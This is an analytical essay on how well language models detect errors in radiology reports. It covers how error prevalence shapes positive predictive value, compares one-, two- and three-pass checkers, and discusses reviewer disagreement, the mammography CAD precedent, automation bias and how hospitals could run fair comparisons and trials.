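PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In their multipass study, Kim and colleagues use the example of a checker with 90% specificity, used where 1% of reports contain an error. Of 1,000 reports, 10 contain an error and 990 don't. Even a checker that catches all 10 will wrongly flag 99 others, which is about ten false alarms for each real error and a PPV of 9%. Higher sensitivity can't help, because this checker already catches every error. Raising its specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10 and lift the PPV to 50%.

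Errors were more common in Kunming, where 4.6% of reports contained one. In 1,000 such reports, a checker with a sensitivity of 99% catches nearly all of the 46 faulty ones. If its specificity is 99.0%, it also flags 9 or 10 of the 954 error-free reports, and its PPV is 83%. Wang and colleagues reported a PPV of 90%, which requires a specificity of about 99.5%, or 5 false alarms. They rounded the specificity to 0.99, which is consistent with a PPV anywhere from 76% to 91%. Half a percentage point of specificity affects the PPV here more than ten points of sensitivity would.

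A rearranged formula gives the number of false alarms for each error caught:

false alarms per error caught = (1 − specificity) / sensitivity × (error-free reports / faulty reports)

The last term is 99 when 1% of reports are faulty, about 21 at Kunming's rate, and 1 when half of them are. So a checker tested on a set where half the reports are faulty will raise 99 times as many false alarms for each error it catches when it is used on reports with a 1% error rate.

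### What a half-faulty test hides

The PPVs in published tests are often high because the researchers put errors in so many of the reports. The extreme case is the test by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, in which every report contained an error, so any software would have had a PPV of 100%.

The same effect appears in a sample of 1,000 Wuhan reports. Pan and colleagues described the sample as random, but 506 of its reports contained an error, compared with 4.2% of ordinary Wuhan reports. Their software caught 437 of the 506, and 88.3% of its flags were right. The published accuracy is consistent with 58 false alarms among the 494 error-free reports, or 11.7%. At the same rates, only about a quarter of the flags would be right in ordinary Wuhan reports.

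For *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), researchers planted errors in 11,500 reports on PET/CT scans, which combine CT with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. They compared general language models with much smaller ones trained on such reports. A small model wrongly flagged 5.8% of error-free reports, substantially fewer than the general models did. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 94.4%, which implies a sensitivity of about 95%.

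The table shows what these results would mean at lower error rates, assuming the false-positive rates Zhou and colleagues reported in Wenzhou are shares of the 100 error-free reports in their test.

| Checker or reader | Errors caught | Error-free reports flagged | PPV if half are faulty | PPV if 4.6% are faulty | PPV if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented checker | 90% | 10% | 90% | 30% | 8% |
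| Pan and colleagues' software | 86% | 11.7% | 88% | 26% | 7% |
| Small PET/CT model | 95% | 5.8% | 94% | 44% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Wenzhou | 83% | 3% | 97% | 57% | 22% |
| Junior radiologists, Wenzhou | 80% | 1% | 99% | 79% | 45% |

When half the reports in a test contain errors, DeepSeek-R1 and the junior radiologists have similar PPVs, 97% and 99%. If only 1% of reports contained errors, the radiologists' flags would be right twice as often as the model's. Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the model's false-positive rate and the radiologists', but the Wenzhou test had only 100 error-free reports, on which the model raised 3 false alarms and the radiologists raised 1. Even a reader who raises no false alarms in 100 error-free reports could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Distinguishing a specificity of 99.0% from one of 99.5% takes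 thousands of error-free reports.

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, researchers in Guangzhou gave DeepSeek-R1 the same instructions and examples for two sets of reports. On a test set in which half the reports contained errors, it found 54 errors and raised 5 false alarms, a PPV of 91.5%. On 800 ordinary emergency reports, it found 117 errors and raised 90 false alarms, a PPV of 56.5%.

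The lower error rate explains about half of that fall, and possibly much more. At the test's rate of 5 false alarms per 100 reports, the model would have raised 40 in the 800 reports, and its PPV would have been 75%. If all 5 false alarms in the test came from the 50 error-free reports, the model would have raised 68, and its PPV would have been 63%. It actually raised 90. Three readers had checked that the test reports contained no other errors, so those reports may have been tidier than ordinary ones.

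### One, two or three passes

Kim and colleagues designed their multipass study to cut false alarms. They drew 250 reports each on X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI examinations from the public Boston database and compared three ways of checking them:

1. In the one-pass version, OpenAI's o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, read the whole report, looked for errors and ruled out false alarms, all in response to a single prompt.
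2. In the two-pass version, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano first stripped the report down to its findings and impression. Then o3 did the same job as before on the shorter text.
3. In the three-pass version, GPT-4.1-nano stripped the report, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 then re-examined each of them in a separate step.

Two doctors judged every flag, and two radiologists made the final decision. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 60 seconds of a radiologist's time per flagged report, at $4.74 a minute.

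| Version | Reports flagged | Real errors | False alarms | PPV | Reviewer cost per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 191 | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $75 |
| Two passes | 164 | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $60 |
| Three passes | 88 | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $30 |

(Kim and colleagues give 192 flagged reports for the one-pass version, but their real errors and false alarms add up to 191.)

The review cost per real error found is the cost of reviewing one flag divided by the PPV, so raising the PPV from 6.3% to 15.9% cuts that cost by 60%. Running the software adds less than a dollar per error. If the flags that remain after three passes are harder to judge and take two minutes each, the cost doubles to $60, still below the one-pass figure.

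Some of the one-pass version's false alarms came from parts of the report that nobody would proofread closely. In one report, the heading and the text gave different dates for an earlier scan. Both dates were legitimate, but o3 flagged them as a contradiction. Removing the headings prevented such mistakes. The two-pass version still compared words too literally. One report stated that there were no masses in the low pelvis but described cancer in the pelvic bones, and o3 flagged a conflict even though the statements were about different parts of the body. It also flagged a report that called the liver's overall shape normal and then described lesions in it. The separate re-examination removed both false alarms.

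To see what kinds of false alarm remained, two radiologists classified a random 30 from each version.

| Kind of false alarm | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable wording that the model wanted to replace with a preferred term | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Claimed contradiction without enough support | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Headings, mismatched sections, abbreviations or spelling | 7 | 2 | 0 |
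| Fault introduced by stripping the report | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the three-pass version's improvement came from the first two rows, although Kim and colleagues emphasise that it eliminated the false alarms in the third. Total false alarms fell by 105, from 179 in the one-pass version. If the samples are typical, the third row accounted for about 42 of that fall, while false alarms in the first two rows fell from about 138 to 72. The re-examination therefore roughly halved the false alarms that depend on clinical judgement, though these make up nearly all of the ones that remain.

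The samples also weaken one explanation for the low PPV, which is that Kim and colleagues counted correctly flagged typing errors as false alarms. They call 16% a lower bound partly for this reason. None of the 30 sampled false alarms from the three-pass version was about spelling. Even if as many as 10% of all false alarms were correctly flagged typing errors, counting them as real errors would raise the PPV only to about 24%.

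Longer reports had far more false alarms. The one-pass version flagged 89 of the 250 CT reports (36%) but 19 of the 250 X-ray reports (8%), which were less than half as long. The three-pass version flagged 35 CT reports and 10 X-ray reports. When Kim and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini in the three-pass version, the PPV dropped to 8.1%, about the same as o3's PPV with two passes.

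Kim and colleagues also tried all three versions on 300 reports from each of two public collections of chest X-ray reports, CheXpert and Open-i. The three-pass version had the highest PPV in both, 13.3% and 10.5%. They describe this as confirmation, but it is weak, because each collection yielded only two real errors and none of the differences was statistically significant. On Open-i, whose reports had already been heavily cleaned, adding the stripping step nearly doubled the false alarms, from 22 to 41.

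The three-pass version left 912 reports unflagged. Reviewers read only those that another version had flagged, so the software's sensitivity is unknown. Specificity is easier to estimate, because nearly all the reports are error-free however many errors the software missed. It was about 82% for one pass and 92% for three.

Proofreading a sample of the unflagged reports would have put an upper limit on the number of missed errors. If a radiologist had proofread a random 300 of the 912 unflagged reports and found no errors, there would probably be no more than about 9 errors among the 912, and the sensitivity would be at least about 60%. At 60 seconds a report, this would have taken five hours and cost about $1,400. These estimates would also depend on how many errors the radiologist overlooked.

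### When the reviewers disagree

Kim and colleagues settled each flag with a single verdict. An earlier American study, *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the PPV can depend on the way researchers reach that verdict. The researchers used GPT-4 and a version of Meta's Llama 3 that they had trained further on about 1,800 chest X-ray reports, most of them written by GPT-4. They ran both models on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports from patients with heart failure at a New York hospital, and counted a report as flagged only if both models found the same type of error in it. That left 606 reports, or 1.1%.

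Two radiologists, with 5 and 1.5 years' experience, then reviewed 200 of the 606 reports, 50 for each of four error types. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one confirmed it in 163. The PPV is therefore 50% if both must agree and 82% if one is enough.

| Error type | Llama 3's PPV in the test | GPT-4's PPV in the test | Real reports: both radiologists agreed | Real reports: at least one agreed |
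|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as a normal heart in the findings and an enlarged one in the impression | 87% | 73% | 24% | 62% |
| Left and right | 83% | 77% | 60% | 76% |
| Interval change | 91% | 66% | 30% | 92% |
| Transcription | 91% | 89% | 84% | 96% |

The two radiologists disagreed about 64 of the 200 reports, giving a kappa of only 0.29 to 0.36, depending on how many of the disputed flags each one accepted. In ordinary work a single radiologist answers each alert, and on average one of these two would have accepted 66% of the flags. That is a better estimate of what a hospital would see than the 50% that both accepted or the 82% that at least one accepted.

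Almost half the disputes were about interval change. The term suggests a change since an earlier scan, but Sun and colleagues defined it as any alteration of key information, including measurements. In one of their examples, the pneumonia is in one lung in the findings but in both lungs in the impression. With such a loose definition, two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a report belonged in the category.

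The first two columns of the table come from a test in which half the reports contained an error. On real reports, the PPV for negation errors was 24% by the stricter rule, lower than either model achieved alone in the test, even though requiring two models to agree should make flags more reliable. The main reason is probably that errors are rarer in real reports, but the training may also have contributed. When two experts checked a sample of the planted errors, only 30 of the 48 labeled as negation errors were correctly labeled. Most of the others were findings missing from the impression, so Llama 3 may have learned to flag these as contradictions.

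The 50% and 82% also may not hold for all 606 flagged reports, because Sun and colleagues reviewed 50 reports of each error type regardless of how common the type was. If most of the 606 were flagged for transcription errors, the overall PPV would be higher than in the sample, and if most were flagged for negation errors, it would be lower.

Sun and colleagues call both figures accuracy rates, as does RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*. Accuracy would also count the errors in the 54,733 reports that the two models did not jointly flag, and the radiologists read none of those. Requiring agreement between models effectively cuts false alarms, but it discards every error that only one of them detected.

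### Why the published values run from 5% to 90%

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that were real errors, was about 5% for GPT-4 on head CT reports, 56.5% in Guangzhou and 90% in Kunming. Counting real errors and false alarms separately makes much of the gap easier to understand.

| Study | Real errors flagged per 1,000 reports | False alarms per 1,000 reports | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
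| Kim and colleagues, head CT | 10 | About 180 | 5% |
| Kim and colleagues, three passes | 14 | 74 | 16% |
| *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* | 146 | 113 | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, both radiologists agreed | 5 | 6 | 50% |
| Sun and colleagues, at least one agreed | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | 46 | 5 | 90% |

DeepSeek-R1 in Guangzhou raised more than half as many false alarms as GPT-4 did on head CT reports, but it had about 15 times as many real errors to find. If only 1% of the Guangzhou reports had been faulty, DeepSeek-R1's PPV would have been at most 7%, hardly better than GPT-4's. In Kunming, real errors were about five times as common as in the head CT reports, and Qwen3's false alarms were about 36 times rarer than GPT-4's. Qwen3 would have had a PPV of about 65% even at a prevalence of 1%. GPT-4 would have reached only about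 21% at Kunming's prevalence if its false alarm rate had stayed the same.

The difference in real errors is partly due to when researchers collected the reports. The Guangzhou reports were probably drafts that no senior radiologist had corrected. The Boston reports in the head CT study were final, and Kim and colleagues used only those that doctors had judged free of errors, so any real errors left for GPT-4 to find were ones those doctors had missed.

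The PPV depends on what counts as an error, even when the flags stay the same. If reviewers in Guangzhou had rejected the 56 omissions as matters of choice, the PPV would have been 29%. But the researchers also judged 17 of the 90 false alarms potentially beneficial. Seven of these were for relevant details missing from the impression, such as a compressed nerve root, and seem similar to the omissions the researchers had counted as errors. Counting all 17 as correct would raise the PPV to 65%. The head CT figure would have risen from 5% to about 18% if Kim and colleagues had also counted the 14% of false alarms they considered potentially useful.

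Wang and colleagues used a broad definition of error that included misspellings, wrong numbering and ambiguous punctuation. Such slips are easy to verify, and Qwen3's flags for numbering, units and punctuation were almost always right. Its flags were right 83% of the time for omissions and 75% of the time for contradictions between the findings and the impression. Even if only contradictions counted as errors, Qwen3's flags would therefore be right far more often than those of the three-pass software in Boston.

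The way researchers labelled the reports probably doesn't explain Kunming's high PPV either. The two senior radiologists there did not see the model's flags, so any real error that only Qwen3 flagged counted as a false alarm. In Boston, reviewers of the multipass software saw each flag next to the model's explanation, which may have persuaded them to accept some doubtful ones. Both effects would lower Kunming's PPV relative to Boston's.

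But one of the Kunming figures casts doubt on the 90%. When Wang and colleagues were choosing a model, Qwen3 was 96% accurate on 10,000 randomly selected reports, which means about 400 wrong answers. On the full collection of 95,582 reports, it gave only 644 wrong answers. At the rates for the full collection, it should have given about 75 on the 10,000. Unless the two figures measure different things, something probably changed between the runs, perhaps the instructions. If most of the 400 wrong answers were false alarms, Qwen3's PPV in the first run was closer to 54%.

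The models and their instructions must also account for some of the gap. Better instructions more than doubled o3's PPV in the multipass study, and according to Kim and colleagues, adding examples raised GPT-4's PPV on head CT reports from about 5% to 12%. The GPT-4 gain is uncertain because the researchers re-ran only the reports that it had already flagged wrongly. Qwen3 is newer than GPT-4, but it also read different reports in a different language, so we can't tell from the published results how much of its advantage comes from the model. Running Qwen3 on the same 1,000 Boston reports, which are public, would help separate these effects.

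## Whether matching radiologists on a test shows clinical value

Language models have matched or beaten radiologists in several proofreading tests. From there it is a short step to the conclusion that a hospital which installs such a model will serve its patients better. The step needs five more claims to be true:

1. The errors in the test are like those that radiologists make in ordinary work.
2. Errors that show in the text are the ones that harm patients.
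3. The radiologists in the test worked as they do in practice.
4. Radiologists act on the alerts, and the alerts don't make them careless.
5. The checker catches errors that nobody would otherwise have caught.

A checker could get a perfect test score even if all five were false.

### Whether the test errors are the real ones

Researchers who plant errors must choose which kinds. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues planted equal numbers of four kinds, one of them physically impossible findings. Kim and colleagues' multipass software found 18 real errors in American reports, of which nine were wrong locations, three were omissions, three were additions and three were wrong numbers. In Wuhan nearly all the errors were spelling mistakes, and in Guangzhou almost half were omissions.

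The mix of error types can determine whether a model or a radiologist catches more errors. In the Wenzhou test, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the radiologists overall, but it was weak on text that should have been deleted and strong on wrong words. If detection rates stayed the same in a hospital where errors were split evenly between these two kinds, the model would catch about 73% of them and a typical radiologist from the test about 82%.

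The number of planted errors in a report can also affect how radiologists judge its findings. In *RadMatch*, radiologists who didn't know what the researchers had planted judged 83% of the added findings insignificant in reports with one or two planted errors, but only 65% in reports with five to seven. An added finding may seem more serious in a report with many other mistakes.

Testing on real errors, as Zhou and colleagues did with a hospital's modification records and Wang and colleagues did with signed reports, makes the kinds of error realistic, though each hospital still has its own mix. With planted errors, researchers know where every error is and can count the misses. A hospital can use either sort of test if the researchers publish results for each kind of error, because it can then weight them by its own mix. GPT-4.1 caught 66.5% of the errors in Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues'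 test, where each of the four kinds made up a quarter of the total. If impossible findings had made up only 5% and the other three kinds had shared the rest equally, the same detection rates would have given 73%. The hospital would have to reweight the human scores in the same way.

The mix of errors will also change as radiologists change how they write reports. Software that drafts a report from the images probably won't confuse words that sound alike, but it can fluently describe a fracture that isn't there. A checker that did well on dictated reports would need to be tested again on reports drafted by software.

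### Errors in the text and harm to patients

Papers on text checkers often open with the 3–5% error rate, which comes from studies of misread scans. Wang and colleagues misstate it. They put error rates in busy departments as high as 15–20% and write that 3–5% of *these errors* carry a real risk of delay or harm, which would be between 0.5% and 1% of reports. In the studies behind the figure, 3–5% is a share of examinations.

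Suppose that 1,000 reports contain 40 misreadings, in line with the usual rate, and 46 text errors, as in Kunming. A perfect text checker would remove the 46 text errors but leave nearly all of the misreadings, because most misreadings are perceptual and the report doesn't mention the abnormality. The misreading rate therefore can't be used to estimate how much such a checker can achieve.

Text errors can be dangerous too, but the dangerous ones are rare. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 checked 638 reports and flagged 90 (14.1%). It graded 44 of the 90 as minor, 40 as major and 6 as critical, so fewer than 1% of the reports got a critical flag. Eighty of the flags were for mismatches between or within the findings and the impression. These are the model's own grades, and some of the flags were presumably false alarms. Wang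 and colleagues did not grade severity.

The figures from Wuhan support the same point and cover far more reports. Pan and colleagues found that after the hospital introduced its checker, spelling mistakes fell from 4,126 to 872 per 100,000 reports, and wrong-side errors fell from 64 to 24. The drop in spelling mistakes was about 80 times the drop in wrong-side errors.

That is still a respectable argument for a checker. If the software caused the whole fall, it prevented about 340 reports from naming the wrong side in sixteen months. But a text checker protects a hospital against a few serious slips and many trivial ones, and the 3–5% rate is irrelevant to the decision to buy one.

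### Checkers that also see the images

A checker could catch misreadings if it had the scan as well as the report. The most detailed evidence from daily work covers only unexpected pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung that can make it collapse. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe a model that drafts a report from each plain X-ray at Northwestern University's 12-hospital system. For 80 days in 2024, they used the drafts to search 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothorax, without showing the alerts to doctors.

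The system flagged 78 X-rays, about one a day. According to the radiologists' final reports, 56 of them (72%) showed a pneumothorax. Only 24 met all the study's criteria, which required a call to the patient's doctors and excluded cases such as small, harmless pneumothoraxes. The system caught 73% of the 33 cases that met these criteria.

Those 33 cases are about one in 3,000 X-rays, far rarer than errors in reports. The alarm still had a PPV of 31% by the strictest count because it wrongly flagged only about 0.06% of the other X-rays. Kim and colleagues' three-pass text checker flagged about 7.5% of reports in which reviewers confirmed no error. It is much easier to look for one distinctive finding than for anything that might be wrong.

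The study cannot show how many misses by radiologists the alarm would have prevented, because Huang and colleagues used the radiologists' final reports as the reference standard. If the alarm had found a pneumothorax that the radiologist overlooked, the finding would have counted as a false alarm. The study does show a possible gain in speed. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the treating doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after an attending reread the X-ray.

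A broader checker could draft its own report and compare it with the radiologist's. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) reports that three radiologists rated each original report and each report drafted by a model called MAIRA-X, and the quality was similar. That is impressive for a drafting tool, but if a checker's report differed from the radiologist's, either could be wrong, as with a second radiologist of equal skill.

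The two reports would also differ most of the time. At Northwestern, the radiologists' edits to the drafts were equivalent to changing a median of 31% of the words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Many of those edits were presumably stylistic, so the checker would have to identify which differences matter before raising an alert.

### The precedent of mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious spots on an image for the radiologist to recheck. It did well in early tests on mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a 2003 test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whose screening had been negative but who developed cancer before the next round.

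With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. In total, the software led to 58 more correct detections and 118 more unnecessary recalls.

A quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in American screening. At the test's rates, CAD would find about one extra cancer for every 2,000 women screened and recall about 140 more healthy women. Even this may overstate CAD's benefit, because all 31 cancers in the test had been missed at an earlier reading, which left unusual room for improvement.

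The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. The software was already routine by the time large studies of its use in ordinary practice appeared.

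Researchers examined 1.6 million mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 and found that computer-aided detection (CAD) came with more false alarms and no significant gain in cancers found. A later study compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. The software was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

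The mammography studies show that a clear gain in a reader test can disappear in ordinary work, even after a regulator has approved the software and insurers have paid for it. A text checker could still do better than CAD did, because a radiologist can confirm a contradiction between "left" and "right" by reading the report, but may need a biopsy to find out whether a faint shadow marked on a mammogram is cancer. Modern models are also much more capable than the software of 1998.

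### Proofreading in a test and at work

Wang and colleagues say their test was limited because the radiologists couldn't see the scans. They also warn that the recorded times reflect only the experimental task.

The test was a fair comparison of proofreading because neither the radiologists nor the software could see the scans. In hospitals, though, radiologists can open the scan, so the test doesn't show how the software compares with them in practice. An attending checking a resident's draft may see that a fracture is on the right when the report says "left", even if the text is consistent throughout.

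A test also leaves out some of the difficulties of ordinary work. Wang and colleagues write that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review over 100 reports a day, and any reader may start to skim after 30 clean reports in a row. Kim and colleagues point out that studies with planted errors assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when errors become rare. That assumption is doubtful for people but reasonable for a model that reads each report separately, although reports in practice may differ from those in the studies.

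Radiologists might therefore do better or worse at work than in a test, and the only way to find out is to measure them at work. Northwestern measured how long they took, using its reporting system to compare 11,980 X-rays that had a drafted report with 11,980 that the same radiologists had read before they had the drafts. The average time per X-ray fell from 189 to 160 seconds. It did not change for a control group of radiologists who never used the drafts, so a hospital-wide change probably did not cause the drop.

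### Whether radiologists heed alerts

Kim and colleagues say that even their best version raises too many alerts for a busy department, and they warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start to ignore all alerts. Hospitals tolerate low PPVs in some alerts, such as those for sepsis, because missing a case could be fatal. A wrong word in a report is rarely that urgent, so radiologists may tolerate fewer false alarms from a checker.

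Alert rates can also differ greatly between colleagues. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 4.8% of one radiologist's reports and 27.5% of another's. The second radiologist might make more mistakes, or might just write in a style that the model flags more often.

Kim and colleagues suggest timing alerts by urgency. Alerts would appear almost at once for emergency and intensive care patients, before discharge for routine inpatients, and in batches before the next appointment for outpatients. They also suggest starting with high-risk patients only.

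The checker in Wuhan gives a hint of how radiologists respond. The software very likely counted the errors itself, both before and after its introduction. In that case, the 0.85% of reports that still had an error afterwards are mostly ones in which a radiologist saw the flag and left the text alone. The rate had been 4.19%, which suggests that radiologists acted on about four flags in five. (In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 reports the software wrongly flagged far more than 4.19% of them, so somebody may have filtered the flags before the count.)

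The share would be lower if radiologists had also started to make fewer mistakes, and several told the researchers that the reminders had made them more careful. The 46 radiologists in the study together produced about 1,800 reports a day, so at the earlier error rate each would have seen fewer than two flags a day. Forty-four of them said they were satisfied with the checker.

If the software counted the errors itself, the fall from 4.19% to 0.85% exaggerates the improvement, because both figures leave out the errors that it can't recognise and did nothing to remove.

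### Whether alerts make radiologists careless

Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, as one reason radiology departments have been slow to adopt AI. The most worrying numbers again come from mammography. In the digital comparison, 107 of the radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. The researchers advised caution because this was only a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases. But in a separate reader study, radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality if the software had not marked it.

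For errors in the text, some carelessness might be affordable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a text error and that radiologists normally notice 70 of them before signing, which leaves 30. If a checker then catches 80% of those, 6 remain. If the radiologists came to rely on the checker and stopped proofreading altogether, it would leave 20, which is still an improvement on 30. A checker that caught only 60% would leave 40, more than before it arrived. (These sums assume that the software finds the errors radiologists overlook as easily as the rest.)

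Carelessness about the images would do much more harm, since a text checker catches almost no misreadings. In Nottingham, consultants who checked residents' on-call scans made changes that could alter treatment in 56 of every 1,000. If a clean result from a checker led them to look at the images a little less closely and miss one in ten of these, five or six more would get through per 1,000 scans. Kim and colleagues' software found 14 text errors per 1,000 reports, and not all of those mattered to patients, so a small loss of attention to the images could cancel out the whole benefit.

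Convincing explanations might make it harder for radiologists to notice a checker's mistakes. Three radiologists gave Qwen3's explanations of the errors it found in Kunming an average of 4.57 out of 5. The ratings show that the explanations are clear and plausible, but a radiologist also has to notice when a plausible explanation is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' system, reviewers accept or reject a flag with one click, which saves time but also makes it easy to agree without checking. Kim and colleagues note that deploying a checker raises the question of who is liable for the errors it misses.

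### What existing checks already catch

A checker that runs on residents' drafts will find many errors that an attending would have corrected anyway. Salam and colleagues describe this senior review as legally mandated, so a hospital can't save money by replacing it with software. The checker's benefit is limited to errors the attending would have missed.

None of these studies measured errors in the same reports before and after senior review, but two of them allow a very rough estimate. Software found errors in 14.6% of the Guangzhou reports, which were probably drafts, and 4.6% of Kunming's reports still had an error after senior review. If the two hospitals were alike, senior radiologists would be catching about two-thirds of the errors. A perfect checker would then find 146 faulty drafts in 1,000, but only 46 of them would still have had an error when signed. The hospitals surely differ,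 and so did their definitions of an error, so the share that senior radiologists catch could be much higher or lower.

Catching an error before the attending sees it can still be useful. It saves the attending a correction, and the resident learns of the mistake immediately. It can also matter for patient care, because doctors sometimes act on a preliminary report before the attending reviews it. These benefits are different from preventing errors in signed reports, and a study that claims them should measure them.

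The gain is probably largest for radiologists who dictate and sign their own reports. Salam and colleagues write that tools that check more than spelling and grammar are not routinely available. Even for these radiologists, a hospital estimating the gain should exclude errors that its existing software would catch, such as a side (left or right) that conflicts with the order.

### Peer review of AI-drafted reports

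The Northwestern researchers also tested whether reports got worse when radiologists started from a model's draft. Their study evaluated a drafting tool, so it isn't evidence that checkers work, but its method is well suited to testing them.

Radiologists reviewed 800 of the X-ray reports, half of them written with a draft from the model. They didn't know which reports had used a draft or who had written them, and none reviewed their own. They rated clinical accuracy from 1 (disagreement with most of the report) to 4 (every finding appropriately described). The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant for accuracy (p = 0.41) or for the quality of the text (p = 0.06). If radiologists had accepted the model's mistakes, the reports written with a draft might have had more omissions or extraneous content, but they did not have significantly more of either.

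This is reassuring, but the reviewers often disagreed. They agreed unanimously on clinical accuracy for only 61% of the X-rays, and Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.4. When reviewers disagree this much, a modest decline in quality is hard to detect.

Addenda are an even weaker measure. Radiologists added them to 16 of the 11,980 reports written without drafts and 17 of the 11,980 written with drafts. These counts are too small to rule out that drafts halved or doubled the true rate.

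The study was not randomised. The radiologists had to select a template to see the draft, so they may have used the draft more often for X-rays on which it helped. That would exaggerate the time saved, about 98 hours over the 11,980 X-rays. Huang and colleagues say researchers need further experimental evidence before generalising the results.

### What a fair comparison needs

A hospital that wants to know whether a checker is worth having could compare it with a human proofreader under these conditions:

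- Both check the same consecutive reports, at the stage where the checker would run, with nothing added or removed.
- Both look for the same types of error under one written definition, and the results are separate for each type and level of severity.
- The judges don't know whether a flag came from the software or the proofreader.
- The judges also read a random sample of the reports that neither of them flagged.
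- The hospital counts false alarms and minutes for both, including the time to open the scan and correct the report.

Having judges check a sample of unflagged reports is the step that studies most often leave out. Without it, nobody knows how many errors the radiologists and the model both missed. Blind judging matters because judges could otherwise favor a model's well-written explanation over a colleague's terse note.

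The proofreader and the automated checker also have to be scored using the same definition of an error. If typing errors counted only for the proofreader, the two scores would be very different even if both had marked the same words.

### A worked example with 1,000 reports

Proofreading 1,000 reports at a minute each takes almost 17 hours. Reviewing only the 88 that Kim and colleagues' best version flagged takes about an hour and a half and finds 14 errors.

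The number of errors the proofreader would find depends on how many the reports contain, which Kim and colleagues' study can't show. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 80%, roughly the rate for radiologists in Wenzhou. The last column is the proofreader's extra 912 minutes divided by the number of extra errors found.

| Errors in the 1,000 reports | Found by proofreader | Found by reviewing 88 flags | Extra errors found by proofreader | Extra minutes for each |
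|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 | 14 | None | |
| 20 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 456 |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 91 |
| 46 | 37 | 14 | 23 | 40 |

If the reports contain fewer than about 18 errors, the checker finds more errors than the proofreader in a tenth of the time. If they contain 46, as in Kunming, the proofreader finds more than twice as many as the checker, and the hospital has to decide whether each extra error found is worth 40 minutes of a radiologist's time. To find out which case applies, somebody has to proofread reports that the checker passed.

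The choice is easier if the hospital has only 88 minutes. In that time, a proofreader could read 88 reports picked at random, and would find about one error if there were 14 in the 1,000 reports, or about three if there were 46. Reviewing the flagged reports instead would find 14 errors. Random reading would match that only if more than one report in six contained an error, a higher rate than the Guangzhou team found in reports that were probably drafts.

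The hospital could also spend the 88 minutes rereading scans. At 10 to 15 minutes per CT, a radiologist could reread six to nine. Three departments checked all their on-call CT reports, or all their on-call CT and MRI reports, most of them written by trainees, and made clinically important changes to about 6%. At that rate, the rereading would find a third to a half of an important misreading on average. Reviewing the checker's flags is a better use of the time if at least one in 26 to 40 of the text errors matters as much as an important misreading. That seems likely, since a wrong side or a missing "no" can change treatment, but 14 errors are too few to be sure. The calculation also assumes that each flag takes only a minute to settle and that the alerts don't distract anyone from the images.

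### How large a trial would have to be

The comparison above would show which errors a checker finds, but not how it changes the signed reports. To measure that, a hospital could randomly show the checker's flags for half its reports and hide them for the other half. Judges who didn't know which half a report came from would then count the errors in the signed versions. The difference between the two halves would account for ignored alerts, careless proofreading and errors that attendings would have corrected anyway.

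Such a trial needn't be large. If 4.6% of signed reports contained an error and the checker halved that rate, about 1,000 reports in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Proofreading all 2,000 once would take 33 hours and cost about $9,500 at American salaries. At an error rate of 1.4%, the trial would need about 3,300 reports in each group and 110 hours of proofreading. The judges would miss some errors, so these numbers would be somewhat higher.

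Radiologists who learn from the flags might make fewer mistakes in both halves of the trial, which would then understate the benefit. The hospital could randomise radiologists instead of reports, but it would need many more reports because some radiologists make far more mistakes than others. Checking whether anyone had become careless with the images would take the most work, since judges would have to reread the scans.

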